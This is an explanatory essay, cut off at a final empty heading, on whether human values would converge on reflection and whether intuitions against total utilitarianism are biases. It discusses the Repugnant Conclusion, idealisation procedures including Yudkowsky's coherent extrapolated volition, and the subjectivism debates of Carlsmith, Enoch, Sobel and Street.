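# Would human values converge on reflection, and are intuitions against total utilitarianism biases?

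## The two questions and the terms they need

Total utilitarianism is the moral theory that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of welfare, and that people ought to bring about the best outcome they can. Welfare is how well a life goes for the person living it. Many people who encounter the theory find that some of its implications seem plainly wrong. Are those reactions evidence against the theory, or are they errors that careful thought would correct? More generally, would people who thought about morality for far longer and far more intelligently than anyone has so far come to agree about what is valuable, and would their agreement settle the matter?

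### Populations A and Z

Population A has 10 billion people, each with welfare 100. A life with welfare 0 is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Population Z has 10 trillion people, each with welfare 0.2, so their lives are barely worth living. Total welfare is 10 billion × 100, or 1 trillion, in A and 10 trillion × 0.2, or 2 trillion, in Z.

On the total view, one population is better than another if and only if its total welfare is greater. The online survey *Population Ethics* writes this as value = N × Q, where N is the number of people and Q is their average welfare. By this measure, Z is better than A. The average view ranks populations by Q alone, so A is better than Z, because average welfare is 100 in A and 0.2 in Z.

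The same reasoning applies to any population of excellent lives and any level of welfare above zero, however small. Dividing the population's total welfare by that level gives the number of barely worthwhile lives with the same total, and adding one more life makes their total higher. For A and a level of 0.2, the matching number is 5 trillion. This general implication, that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one of excellent lives, is the Repugnant Conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick came close to it when he wrote that population should grow until total happiness, not average happiness, is at its highest. Derek Parfit, the British philosopher who gave the problem its name, made it central in 1984 by showing how hard it is to avoid.

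Most people are said to recoil from ranking Z above A, and the limited evidence from outside philosophy points the same way. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2021), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked American participants which civilisation would be better, one with 1,000 people at welfare +100 or one with a billion people at +50. On average, participants leaned towards the smaller civilisation, even though its total welfare is 500,000 times smaller. Their answers varied a good deal, and some preferred the larger one. A comparison with Z would probably have drawn a stronger reaction, because the lives in Z are far worse than lives at +50.

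### What a thousand years of thought would show

Suppose that everyone now alive could think about A and Z for a thousand years, with unlimited patience and all the relevant facts. At the end, they might all still recoil from Z, they might all have stopped recoiling, or they might be divided. Whether these results would show that A is better, that Z is better, or that nobody knows depends on what the recoil is, how the thousand years of thought affected it, and what, if anything, makes a claim like "A is better than Z" true.

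The recoil is a moral intuition, meaning that A seems better than Z without anyone having inferred this from an argument. Philosophers disagree about what intuitions are. Caviola and colleagues mention David Lewis, who held that they are simply opinions, and others who take them to be distinct from belief and prior to it. On the second view, an intuition can outlast the belief that goes with it, much as a straight stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. "Everyone stopped recoiling" could therefore mean that A no longer seems better to people, or that it seems so as strongly as ever but they have decided not to trust the intuition.

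Reflection, which fills the thousand years, means revising one's moral views in light of facts, arguments, imagined cases and consistency. Someone who recoils from Z might begin by adopting the average view, because it gives the answer she wants. She then considers a world that contains only one person, who is in excruciating pain. Adding a million people whose pain is very slightly less bad would raise the average, so the average view counts this as an improvement. Few people can accept that, and *Population Ethics* reports that the average view has very little support among moral philosophers, in part for this reason. She must therefore change her principle, her verdict on the million, or in the end perhaps her verdict on Z. If she continues until her principles and her judgments about cases fit together stably, she has reached what philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

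We still need to ask what her final view would be right or wrong about. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or would think. For a realist, A may be better than Z even if every human being, after any amount of reflection, denied it. No realist denies that the value of A depends on how its inhabitants feel, since welfare is largely a matter of what goes on in people's minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* (2007) gives the example of an act that is wrong only because of the pain it causes. Its wrongness depends on the victim's mind, but nobody's judgment makes it wrong.

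Anti-realism, the denial of realism, takes three main forms. Noncognitivists think that "A is better than Z" expresses an attitude, something like a cheer for A, rather than a claim that could be true or false. Error theorists think the sentence is meant to state a fact but fails, because there are no facts of that kind. Their view of morality is roughly like an atheist's view of religion. Non-objectivists think there are moral facts, but that people's mental activity constitutes them.

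Subjectivism belongs to this last family. In its narrow sense it is the view that a moral judgment reports the speaker's own attitude, so that "A is better" means roughly "I favour A". The version that matters most for the thousand-year case is idealising subjectivism, on which something is valuable for a person because an improved version of that person would value it. (How to specify the improvement is a hard problem with its own literature.)

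An idealising subjectivist and a realist would interpret the three results differently. Suppose everyone still recoiled. An idealising subjectivist who accepted the thousand years as the right kind of improvement would conclude that A is better for all of these people, because on this view being better for them just means that they lastingly prefer it. A realist would treat the recoil as evidence that needs explaining. People might recoil because they see something true, or because the human mind cannot take in 10 trillion lives, even after a thousand years of trying.

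Everyone could stop recoiling without accepting the total view. Some might conclude instead that neither population is better. *Population Ethics* describes theories with this result, on which adding a life within some middle band of welfare makes an outcome neither better nor worse, nor exactly as good as before. A realist would also want to know why people had stopped recoiling. Arguments might have shown them that their reaction was a mistake, but over a thousand years they might also have got used to something they were right to mind.

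If the result is a split, with one camp saying that A is better than Z and the other denying it, a realist must hold that one camp is wrong, even if nobody will ever find out which. An idealising subjectivist can say that A is better for one camp and Z for the other, but then faces the practical question of what the two should do together. An error theorist thinks that neither camp's claim was ever true, and so learns nothing about whether A is better from any of the three results.

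Whether people would converge is thus a separate question from whether there is a moral truth, and any answer to one can be combined with any answer to the other. The online essay *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* gives examples. An anti-realist Kantian, who derives morality from requirements of reason that apply to everyone, could agree with a realist that all human beings would end up with the same ideals but disagree about whether those ideals were true. An anti-realist Humean, who derives morality from sentiment, could agree with a different realist that human values differ too much to converge, even though that realist thinks one set of values is correct. The essay also distinguishes the claim that some course of argument would bring everyone to the same view from the stronger claim that only one such course exists. If there were several, with different endpoints, everyone might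 come to prefer Z after a thousand years of one discussion and A after a thousand years of another. "Convergence" therefore means that different people reach the same moral view under a specified kind of reflection.

### Which intuitions count against which claim

Total utilitarianism combines the total view, a claim about which outcomes are better, with the claim that one ought to bring about the best available outcome. A person can accept the first claim, which is about value, without accepting the second, which is about duty. Caviola and colleagues focused their experiments on judgments of value, which they kept separate from judgments about action. They note that people may consider one state of the world better without thinking it required, or even permissible, to produce it.

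The intuition against Z counts against the claim about value, because the example is only about which population is better, not about what anyone should do. A related intuition doesn't involve creating anyone. Suppose that a policy takes 50 units of welfare from one person, which is a catastrophe for her, and gives 0.1 units each to 1,000 other people, who barely notice. The gains add up to 100 units, so on the total view the policy improves the world, and many people find that hard to believe. Switching to the average view to avoid Z doesn't change this result, because when the number of people stays the same, the average rises whenever the total does. The reluctance to let small benefits to many people outweigh a great loss to one is therefore a separate intuition, and theories that block the Repugnant Conclusion may still conflict with it.

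People who raise other familiar objections can accept the total view's ranking of outcomes and still deny that we have a duty to produce the best one. For example, a surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Most people say that she must not, because the patient has a right she may not override. They can say this while granting that five survivors and one death make a better outcome than one survivor and five deaths. Objections based on special ties, as when a parent rescues his own child instead of two strangers, are of the same kind. So is the demandingness objection, that a theory asks too much if it requires people to give away most of what they have.

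The sorting is imperfect. Someone might argue that a world in which surgeons murder patients is worse, and not merely one in which somebody acts wrongly, and rights would then enter the ranking of outcomes. Caviola and Greene, in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, sort people's departures from utilitarianism more finely, into departures from impartiality, maximisation, consequentialism and aggregate welfarism. Aggregate welfarism is roughly what this account calls the total view, and the other headings bear mainly on duty.

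The division mostly limits what any one argument can show. If a psychologist established that people recoil from Z because they have trouble with very large numbers, that would show nothing about the surgeon case, where the numbers are one and five. Because total utilitarianism needs both the claim about value and the claim about duty, a critic needs only one successful objection to either, while a defender must answer the objections to both.

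A and Z still pose a problem if we give up the claim about duty. Most people who reject utilitarianism still think there is some reason to make the world better when doing so breaks no promise, violates no right and requires little sacrifice, and we can stipulate that these conditions hold in the example. In *The Repugnant Conclusion*, Arrhenius and Andersson (2022) therefore treat the conclusion as a problem for every moral theory on which welfare matters at least when other things are equal.

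### How the questions bear on each other

The questions about convergence and bias both involve reflection. People often call an intuition a bias when they think it would not survive careful thought. In that sense, asking whether the recoil from Z is a bias means asking what would happen to that intuition during the thousand years. Biases can also affect convergence. If people disagree about Z because some of them are misled by the size of the numbers, or picture a life at 0.2 as a miserable one, then correcting those errors would bring people closer to a common view.

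Convergence would not settle whether the intuitions against total utilitarianism are biases, because it leaves open which intuitions survive reflection. People might converge on A, with the recoil intact after every test anyone could devise, and then the recoil would not be a bias in the sense just given.

If the recoil is instead a bias, it is poor evidence that A is better than Z, but A might still be better for reasons unrelated to the recoil. People who had all set this intuition aside could also still disagree about much else, such as how much happiness it takes to make up for suffering. Caviola and colleagues asked participants to imagine a world in which everyone is either extremely happy or extremely unhappy, and to say what share would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. The answers averaged 76 per cent, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points.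 Some of that spread may come from different ideas of how bad extreme unhappiness is, but people can disagree about the required share without first settling anything about Z.

Philosophers who work on the subject show the same pattern on a small scale, since some of them agree about how far to rely on an intuition but still disagree about what is valuable. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 scholars jointly state that a theory is not inadequate merely because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. They take no common position on whether the conclusion is true, and they disagree about why implying it should count so little against a theory. Some distrust the intuition, while others rely on different arguments, such as that the conclusion may never matter in practice.

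Parfit's case is harder to classify. He named the conclusion repugnant in 1984 and spent much of the next three decades looking for a theory that avoided it. Parfit (2016) was still proposing ways to do so, including the idea that some goods are so superior that no quantity of lesser goods can outweigh them. But Zuber and colleagues report that in a 2017 paper he called some of his earlier reasoning a mistake, saying that one cannot reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions are implausible. He had changed his mind about how much the intuition could prove. Zuber and colleagues add that he might never have accepted their joint claims.

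## How philosophers define what a person would value after reflection

Parfit changed his mind after some thirty years of reading, arguing and inventing cases. To say what he would have thought after a thousand years, we need to decide what would happen in those years, including whether he would learn every relevant fact, whether he would become cleverer, calmer or kinder, and whether he would think alone or with others. An idealisation procedure is a specified way of improving a person that settles such details. Philosophers who use one treat the improved person's views as what the actual person would value on reflection. The best-known procedures start from different people and improve them in different ways, so they may give different answers about populations A and Z.

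### Ideal observers and fully informed selves

In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that moral claims are claims about how an ideal observer would react. Ben-Moshe quotes his formula in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*: to say that something has an ethical property is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. "A is better than Z" would then mean something like "any ideal observer would favour A over Z". Firth's observer knows every non-ethical fact and can picture all of them vividly at once. He has no personal stake in the matter and no passions that favour particular people or things. His views are consistent, and he is otherwise a normal human being. The facts have to be non-ethical because the definition would be circular if it explained goodness by the reactions of someone who already had to know what was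 good.

Firth's formula doesn't mention the speaker, so two people who argue about Z are both arguing about how ideal observers would react, and they cannot both be right. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends the theory on this ground, since theories that tie moral claims to somebody's state of mind often have trouble explaining how people genuinely disagree. Both people could be wrong, though, if some ideal observers favoured A and others favoured Z, because the formula requires every ideal observer to react the same way. Thomas Carson, whom Ben-Moshe cites, argued in 1984 that if ideal observers would share attitudes on only some moral issues, the theory supports a position between extreme objectivism and extreme relativism.

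Ben-Moshe thinks that Firth's observer is too ideal. Firth accepted that any plausible description of the observer would be partly a description of God, and Ben-Moshe asks how we could know how such a being would react, or why its reactions should bind or motivate us. He prefers Adam Smith's impartial spectator, a more modest figure whom people construct from their everyday experience of judging one another. At first this spectator corrects only for misinformation and self-interest, and he may keep the prejudices of his society. Among slaveholders, "all concerned" might mean only other slaveholders. He becomes a universal spectator when "all concerned" includes everyone an action affects. Even then he might not help much with Z, because philosophers dispute whether creating a person affects that person in the relevant sense.

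Other accounts start from an actual person instead of a neutral observer. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Suppose a man refuses to fly because his mother was terrified of planes. If he recalled the accident figures whenever he felt the aversion, it might fade, which would make it irrational in Brandt's sense. If it survived, it would be rational, however strange it looked to anyone else. Brandt wanted the process to be free of value judgments, so nobody tells the man what is worth wanting. The process also requires only established facts and logic, far less than Firth's observer knows.

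Peter Railton's 1986 account requires much more information. Railton imagines an idealised version of an actual person, called Adam here because Railton's label, A, is also the name of the population. The idealised Adam has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and perfect skill in choosing means to his ends. In the passage quoted in the blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), Railton asks what the idealised Adam would want the ordinary Adam to want if he were in the ordinary Adam's position, rather than what the idealised Adam wants for himself.

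The difference matters because improving people changes what they need. Someone who knows everything has no use for a map, but the ordinary Adam, lost in a strange city, has good reason to want one. Overlooking such changes is known as the conditional fallacy, and Railton designed the extra step to avoid it. Zhuang explains in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that, on this account, the ordinary Adam's objective interests are what the idealised Adam would want for him. They depend on natural facts about him, not on his opinions.

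Brandt is writing about rational desire, and Railton about what is good for a particular person. The idealised Adam might want the ordinary Adam to change jobs and sleep more, but we couldn't infer from this which population is better. Railton goes on to build an account of moral rightness from these individual goods. To apply the method directly to A and Z, however, we would have to ask which population each person's informed self would favour. Unlike Firth's observer, those selves keep their own attachments, so they might well disagree.

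### Narrow and wide reflective equilibrium

John Rawls, who named reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), described a process of revising moral views that anyone can begin without superhuman knowledge. It starts from considered judgments, which people make when they are calm, are adequately informed and have nothing to gain from the answer. Rawls and, in more detail, Norman Daniels (1979) distinguished a narrow version from a wide one. The narrow version requires only the fit described earlier between principles and judgments about cases, and it often produces a tidier form of what the person already thought.

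In the wide version, she also weighs rival principles and the arguments for them, and draws on background theories about what persons are, how societies work and where moral beliefs come from. Her judgments, principles and background theories must all fit together.

The woman in the earlier example, who adopted the average view to avoid preferring Z, might replace it with a theory that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion some other way. If that theory matched all her judgments about cases, she would be in narrow equilibrium. To reach wide equilibrium, she would also have to ask why she recoils from Z. If the best psychology suggested that she recoils because she can't picture 10 trillion lives, she might discount the reaction even though it fitted her theory. This would be a debunking argument, which weakens the support for a belief by showing that its cause does not track the truth. Such arguments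 are used mainly in seeking wide equilibrium. So two people who both report that they have reached "reflective equilibrium" about Z may have tested their intuitions very differently.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The procedures so far improve one person at a time, or imagine an observer who is nobody in particular. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a procedure for the whole of humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute, a research organisation, argued that people should give an extremely powerful artificial intelligence the goal of doing what humans would want if they were improved in a particular way.

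Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster (which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better), were more the person they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together" with everyone else. Under the third condition, killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition if Fred plans it out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified by the plan if he hated Steve less. The fourth condition makes the result reflect conversation and mutual influence rather than what each person would decide alone. The process should also take into account only those desires that people would want it to take into account.

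Yudkowsky describes three ways the extrapolation can become unreliable. Spread is unpredictability in what the improved person would want. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the improved person's wishes to the present person. He would readily agree with wishes at a short distance but find those at a long distance incomprehensible.

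"Coherent" in the name refers to strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, where those wishes are neither muddled nor widely spread and no strong disagreement opposes them. It isn't a majority vote. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent. He also wanted it to be easier to block an action than to start one. Suppose our distant future selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. (Later in the same document he decided that these weighting rules might not belong in the starting procedure at all.)

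The proposal does not assume that everyone would agree, though its name has led some readers to think so. A LessWrong page, also called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that the machine should act only on the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that cohere, and should keep acceptable options open where those wishes could settle in several different places. If human wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, he wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea, likewise says that the machine would act only to the extent that most extrapolated people would predictably want the same things. Nearly all of them might want not to be turned into paperclips, for instance, while disagreeing about much else. If extrapolated humanity were evenly and firmly split between two outcomes,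 the machine would have no instruction to produce either.

### What a claim of convergence has to say

The claim that human values would converge on reflection is vague unless we know whose values are meant. The group could be everyone now alive, all human beings who could ever exist, or all rational creatures. Yudkowsky's proposal draws on the people alive when the machine starts. Firth's definition has a stricter requirement, agreement among all possible ideal observers, although these observers start out more alike than actual people do.

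She also needs to say whether they would agree in their verdicts, principles or motives. An average utilitarian and a believer in absolute rights might both reject Z, but on different principles. Two people could both accept that one ought to relieve suffering, while only one of them felt any inclination to do it. Some theories require agreement in motives. Michael Smith's theory of reasons, for example, depends on fully rational people coming to have the same desires.

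The conditions of reflection also matter, including whether people reflect separately or together. If a thousand people who had never met all came to reject Z, their agreement would be surprising and need an explanation. If they had spent years talking to one another, the explanation might be the same, but they might also have copied the most persuasive speaker. Yudkowsky's condition that people grow up farther together makes convergence more likely and therefore weaker evidence that each person was already moving toward the same view.

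How close people's values must be to count as converging depends on the choice they face. People who differed only about how much happiness makes up for suffering would be close enough for most everyday choices. But if they were ranking two very large populations that contain both happiness and suffering, even a small difference on that question could reverse the ranking.

### The drowning child and the suit

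It is tempting to assume that each person at least has one view that she would reach on reflection, and that the only doubt is whether other people would reach it too. An example from Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, puts that assumption in question. Giovanni finds all of the following intuitive:

- It is wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit.
- It is permissible to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.
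- There is no morally relevant difference between these two cases.

Giovanni's claims can't all be true. If the cases do not differ morally, then letting the child drown and buying the suit are either both wrong or both permissible, but he thinks only one of them is wrong. Any two of the claims are consistent, so he can restore consistency by giving up any one of them.

If he gives up the permission to buy the suit, he sends the money to save the distant child. The same reasoning applies to the next thing he wants to buy, so he may end up giving away most of what he has. He now accepts roughly what total utilitarianism requires of people in his position, though he may have no view about A and Z. If he instead gives up the duty to rescue, he can keep his suit in both cases, but most people would find him monstrous. If he gives up the belief that the cases are alike, he has to say how they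 differ. If the difference is distance, would he be free to let a child drown when he could save her by pressing a button from another country? If the difference is that emergencies at ponds are rare while distant children always need help, he has to say why a child's claim on him should weaken because other children need help too.

These three Giovannis could agree about every fact, including the price of the suit and the number of lives the money would save. Consistency requires only that they give up one of the conflicting claims. Carlsmith stipulates that Giovanni, if forced to choose, would give up the claim that the cases are alike. But that disposition may depend on how he reflects. Another of Carlsmith's characters, Denny, knows that giving $10,000 to an anti-malaria charity would save several lives in expectation, and is inclined to buy a grand piano anyway. If he imagined those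 lives more vividly, he would give the money. Giovanni might likewise give up the suit if his reflection included such imagining, but might not if he calmly compared principles instead. Whether the objection that utilitarianism asks too much survives reflection would then depend on the kind of reflection.

### Which procedure, and who chooses it

A moral realist can, at least in principle, choose between these procedures by asking which one most reliably leads to moral truth. An idealising subjectivist cannot use this standard because, as Carlsmith defines the view, the improved self's attitudes make something valuable for a person rather than detecting a value that exists independently of them.

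Things would be simpler if people's values were written down somewhere in their heads. Carlsmith imagines a robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" in a dedicated slot. We could make this robot more intelligent and check that the slot still said the same thing. Human beings have a tangle of desires, habits and principles instead, and the point of idealisation is to turn the tangle into something definite. That leaves nothing fixed against which to check the result. Brainwashing also turns a tangle into something definite, and a subjectivist needs to say why it doesn't count. (David Enoch and David Sobel have debated why someone who rejects independent moral truth should idealise at all.)

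One approach is to find a procedure that is best whatever the person's own attitudes are, and the obvious candidate is to give her full information. This corrects simple mistakes about means, as in Fred's case. It also has a deeper appeal for people who reject realism, because on their view a person who knows all the facts has nothing left to discover, and what she values is up to her.

Carlsmith's doubts begin with what such a person would be like. To hold all the facts, his idealised self might need a brain the size of a galaxy. He calls this being "galaxy Joe" and imagines it describing its favourite world, which is full of intricate patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines. Galaxy Joe can't explain the appeal, except to say that it is a bit like happiness, and thinks the patterns are probably not conscious. It says that creating a world of happy puppies playing in the grass instead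 would be an absurdly serious mistake. Carlsmith asks whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious that he cannot see, or has turned into an alien that happens to have started out as him. We wouldn't decide whether to put down a dog by asking what a galaxy-sized descendant of the dog's mind would want, and Carlsmith asks what makes the human case different.

There is also more than one galaxy Joe. Carlsmith might learn the same facts and read the same books in a different order and end up with different values. Full information would then fail to determine a single set of values for him. Even one fully informed self would have to resolve conflicts like Giovanni's. If we can't work out what to want for its own sake from the facts we have now, it is hard to see why we could if we had all of them.

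We could also require empathy, calm or a liking for simple principles, but each of these requirements looks like a value judgment that needs its own defence. One suggestion is to use the standards that work in science. Scientists may be right to favour simple theories if the truth about nature is often simple, but a subjectivist thinks there is no independent truth about value, so this reason for favouring simplicity wouldn't apply to values.

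Perhaps, then, the person's actual attitudes should decide what her reflection procedure includes. If she trusts calm reflection and distrusts flattery, it includes only calm reflection. Carlsmith tests this approach by imagining a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. If she regards it as brainwashing, this approach lets her exclude it, which may seem right.

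People are also torn about how to reflect. A person may value both openness to new ideas and loyalty to her present ideals, and these can favour different ways of reflecting. Telling her to resolve the conflict by the best procedure doesn't help, because she is torn about which procedure is best. It is like telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to vote on them by the best rule. It is also unclear why her views about procedure should overrule everything else she cares about. Suppose someone wants a colleague to suffer but wishes he didn't want this. Both are desires, and Carlsmith asks why the second should have authority over the first. Some people would also choose bad procedures. A person might favour one that fixed his beliefs early and kept him ignorant for good, but if his actual attitudes are the final standard, that choice cannot be a mistake.

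We can't rule out that procedure by saying he wouldn't choose it if he were more idealised, unless we can say what kind of idealisation we mean. Defining it as the kind he would choose if he were idealised is circular. We could instead require that the person who comes out of a procedure endorse having gone through it. Carlsmith objects that this test is far too easy to pass. The altruist who became an egoist after reading the novel will be glad she read it, because it showed her what she now thinks is true. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could be just as grateful, so the test doesn't distinguish insight from manipulation.

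Mixing actual and idealised attitudes leads to a different problem, deciding where to stop idealising, which also affects the thousand years of thought about A and Z. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies checking every step for a thousand years more. The procedure could instead use a hundred copies, a billion years, or checkers for the checkers. In practice we stop when we run out of time or money. But a subjectivist who wants the procedure to define what is valuable needs a non-arbitrary reason to stop at a particular point, since a longer process might always have exposed a mistake.

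### Agreement in the limit and harmless vagueness

Carlsmith considers the replies that beyond some point more copies and more years might make no difference, and that a wide range of procedures might lead to roughly the same values. The choice between procedures would then hardly matter. But this is a hope about how minds work, and refining the definition can't establish it. Yudkowsky left open whether different reasonable starting procedures for his own proposal would lead to the same endpoint or to different ones, each best by its own standard. He was prepared to accept several endpoints if they were all good places to live.

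The other reply is that some indeterminacy is harmless. Some people are bald, although nobody can say exactly how few hairs it takes. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealised selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could, and thinks none of the plausible ones would want to torture cats. He can conclude that doing these things would be a mistake for him, even if those selves disagree about much else. He might also reasonably prefer the world any of them would make to the one he would make without further thought.

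This reply works well for bricks and cats but less well for A and Z. If some of a person's plausible idealised selves would favour A and others Z, an idealising subjectivist has to say that neither is determinately better relative to her. She might accept that in theory, but it would give her no guidance in choosing between policies that led to one or the other.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested a more cautious method, in which a person improves herself in small steps and approves each step before taking it. She would start with obvious problems, such as danger and lack of time to think. Carlsmith agreed that it would be reasonable to defer to a self she reached this way. The method avoids a sudden leap to galaxy Joe and doesn't rely only on approval after the fact. But the result can still depend on the order of the steps, since an early choice can shift the balance between her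 conflicting desires. The commenter also accepted that even the simplest steps involve value judgments.

Carlsmith ends up treating idealised selves as advisers whom a person can choose to follow or ignore. A friend of his was distressed by the thought that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith answers that the friend is free to reject that self and the process that produced it, even if every procedure gave the same result.

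## Whether agreement after reflection would settle what is valuable

Suppose that the thousand years are over and every human being favours A. They all know the relevant facts, and their views are stable. Their agreement could matter in three ways. It could make A better than Z (a constitutive role), much as agreement among English speakers makes "dog" the word for dogs. It could be evidence that A is better (an evidential role), as agreement among witnesses is evidence about a car crash although it had no effect on the crash. Or it could settle only what these people should do together (a practical role). Flatmates who all want blue walls can paint them blue without supposing that blue is the correct colour.

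### Whether agreement could make A better

An argument for the constitutive role might go like this:

1. After reflecting in the right way, every human being would favour A over Z.
2. Whatever a person would favour after reflecting in the right way is better relative to that person.
3. If A is better than Z relative to every human being, then A is simply better than Z.
4. So A is simply better than Z.

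We are granting the first premise for the sake of argument, but it contains the phrase "in the right way". Suppose people agree about A only because someone has put a drug in the water supply that makes everyone prefer small, happy populations. A subjectivist will reply that taking a drug isn't reflecting. (The last section described how hard it is to distinguish reflection from other influences without arguing in a circle.) But suppose people take the drug first and reflect afterwards. The drug changes only their starting attitudes, and they then reason for a thousand years without making a mistake.

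The subjectivist could answer that the preferences of drugged people are irrelevant because only human beings as they are now, before the drug, matter. That answers the objection about the drug, but it gives great importance to our present starting attitudes, which nobody chose either. Natural selection and upbringing produced them, though more slowly than a drug would.

The second premise is idealising subjectivism, and it faces a question from Plato's *Euthyphro*. Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because the acts are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. We can likewise ask whether our reflective people favour A because it is better, or whether A is better because they favour it. If asked, they would probably cite the excellent lives in A, not their own preferences. That seems to help the realist, because it treats A's good features as the reason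 for favouring it. But a subjectivist can agree that those features make A better, and still think that excellent lives count in A's favour in the first place because people would care about them after reflection. Similarly, a joke is funny because of its wording and timing, but these wouldn't make it funny in a universe where nobody could be amused.

The question doesn't refute subjectivism, then, but a subjectivist has to accept that if everyone had instead come to favour Z in the right way, they could not all have been mistaken.

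### Enoch's watch and Sobel's ice cream

On the simplest form of subjectivism, whatever a person now approves of is right for her. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) objects that this would make everyone infallible about her own morality, so reflection would have nothing to improve. Idealised subjectivism avoids this by defining what is right for a person as what she would approve of after more thought, which she can be wrong about. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks whether a subjectivist is entitled to make this change.

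Enoch's argument compares desires to a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to change a dying battery, because there is a correct time and the watch may be wrong. But if the time were whatever the watch showed, any reading would be correct, and a dying battery would not be a defect. He thinks the same reasoning applies to desires. Improving them makes sense if they detect what is valuable, but if they create value, it is hard to see what needs improving.

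Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes replies that Enoch considers on behalf of subjectivists. One is that idealised desires give more plausible answers than actual ones. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but points out that a philosopher could construct any number of theories to fit the answers she already accepts, so a theory needs something else in its favour. Another reply is that people already idealise in ordinary life, for example by trying to imagine an option fully before trusting their desire for it. Enoch thinks they do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent fact about value to get right. He makes an exception for subjectivists who admit that they are replacing our ordinary idea of value with a better one. This is a large exception because, as Sobel notes, many of the best-known subjectivists say they are doing this.

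Sobel's own reply is that there is an independent fact to get right, but it concerns what the option is like, not its value. In a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, the testers clean her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. They do this so that she tastes each flavour as it is, and they don't need to believe in a correct favourite that exists apart from her liking.

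The same goes for larger choices. A woman may desperately want to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible and would be miserable. In a sense, she wants the marriage she imagines. Sobel concludes that desires based on accurate information are more truly desires for their objects, and that this gives subjectivists a reason of their own to prefer such desires. Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

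Sobel's reply seems to refute the claim that subjectivists have no reason at all to idealise. It supports informing people about Z, including what a life at 0.2 would be like, but it supports only as much idealisation as an accurate picture of the options requires. Sobel admits that even this may be impossible in some cases, since someone who has had many first kisses can't find out what a first kiss would be like for someone who had never kissed anyone. More importantly for convergence, his reason for idealising does not depend on agreement. If my informed desires have authority because they respond to things as they are, they have it whether or not anyone else's informed desires match them.

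### Caligula and the aliens

The American philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula. This Caligula has all the facts, his only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible, and none of his desires conflicts with that aim. If the second premise is true, torture is valuable relative to him, and his victims' agony gives him no reason to stop.

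Sharon Street, a philosopher who rejects moral realism, accepted this result in a 2009 paper about "ideally coherent eccentrics". She argued that much of our resistance comes from picturing an ordinary human being, whose cruelty would almost certainly frustrate his other concerns. In her view, a creature without such concerns would be far more alien than we tend to imagine, and we would still have every reason of our own to stop him.

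Street made a similar point about Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Suppose his preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he does mind the pain. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), which argues for a different reading of the case, reports Street's point that his earlier and later selves would then be in conflict. On Monday he might plot to make his Tuesday self suffer.

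Street's reply explains some of the discomfort about Caligula. But a realist like Parfit thinks the victims' agony gives Caligula a reason to stop whether or not he cares about it, and describing Caligula as strange doesn't remove that thought. Anyone who finds the thought undeniable should reject the second premise.

The third premise moves from "better relative to every human being" to "simply better", but human beings may not be the only ones who reflect. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, imagines that we had evolved more like social insects, with an overwhelming concern for the community and hardly any for our own survival. Suppose intelligent aliens did evolve this way. After their own thousand years of thinking about A and Z, they all favour Z, because it contains more total welfare and they don't much mind how little each individual gets. If agreement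 among human beings makes A simply better, then agreement among the aliens should make Z simply better, but A and Z can't each be better than the other.

We could say that only human agreement counts, but the aliens could say the same about their own agreement. We could also drop the word "simply" and say that A is better relative to humans and Z is better relative to aliens, which is consistent but gives up the third premise. The remaining option is to require the aliens to agree as well.

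### Michael Smith's requirement

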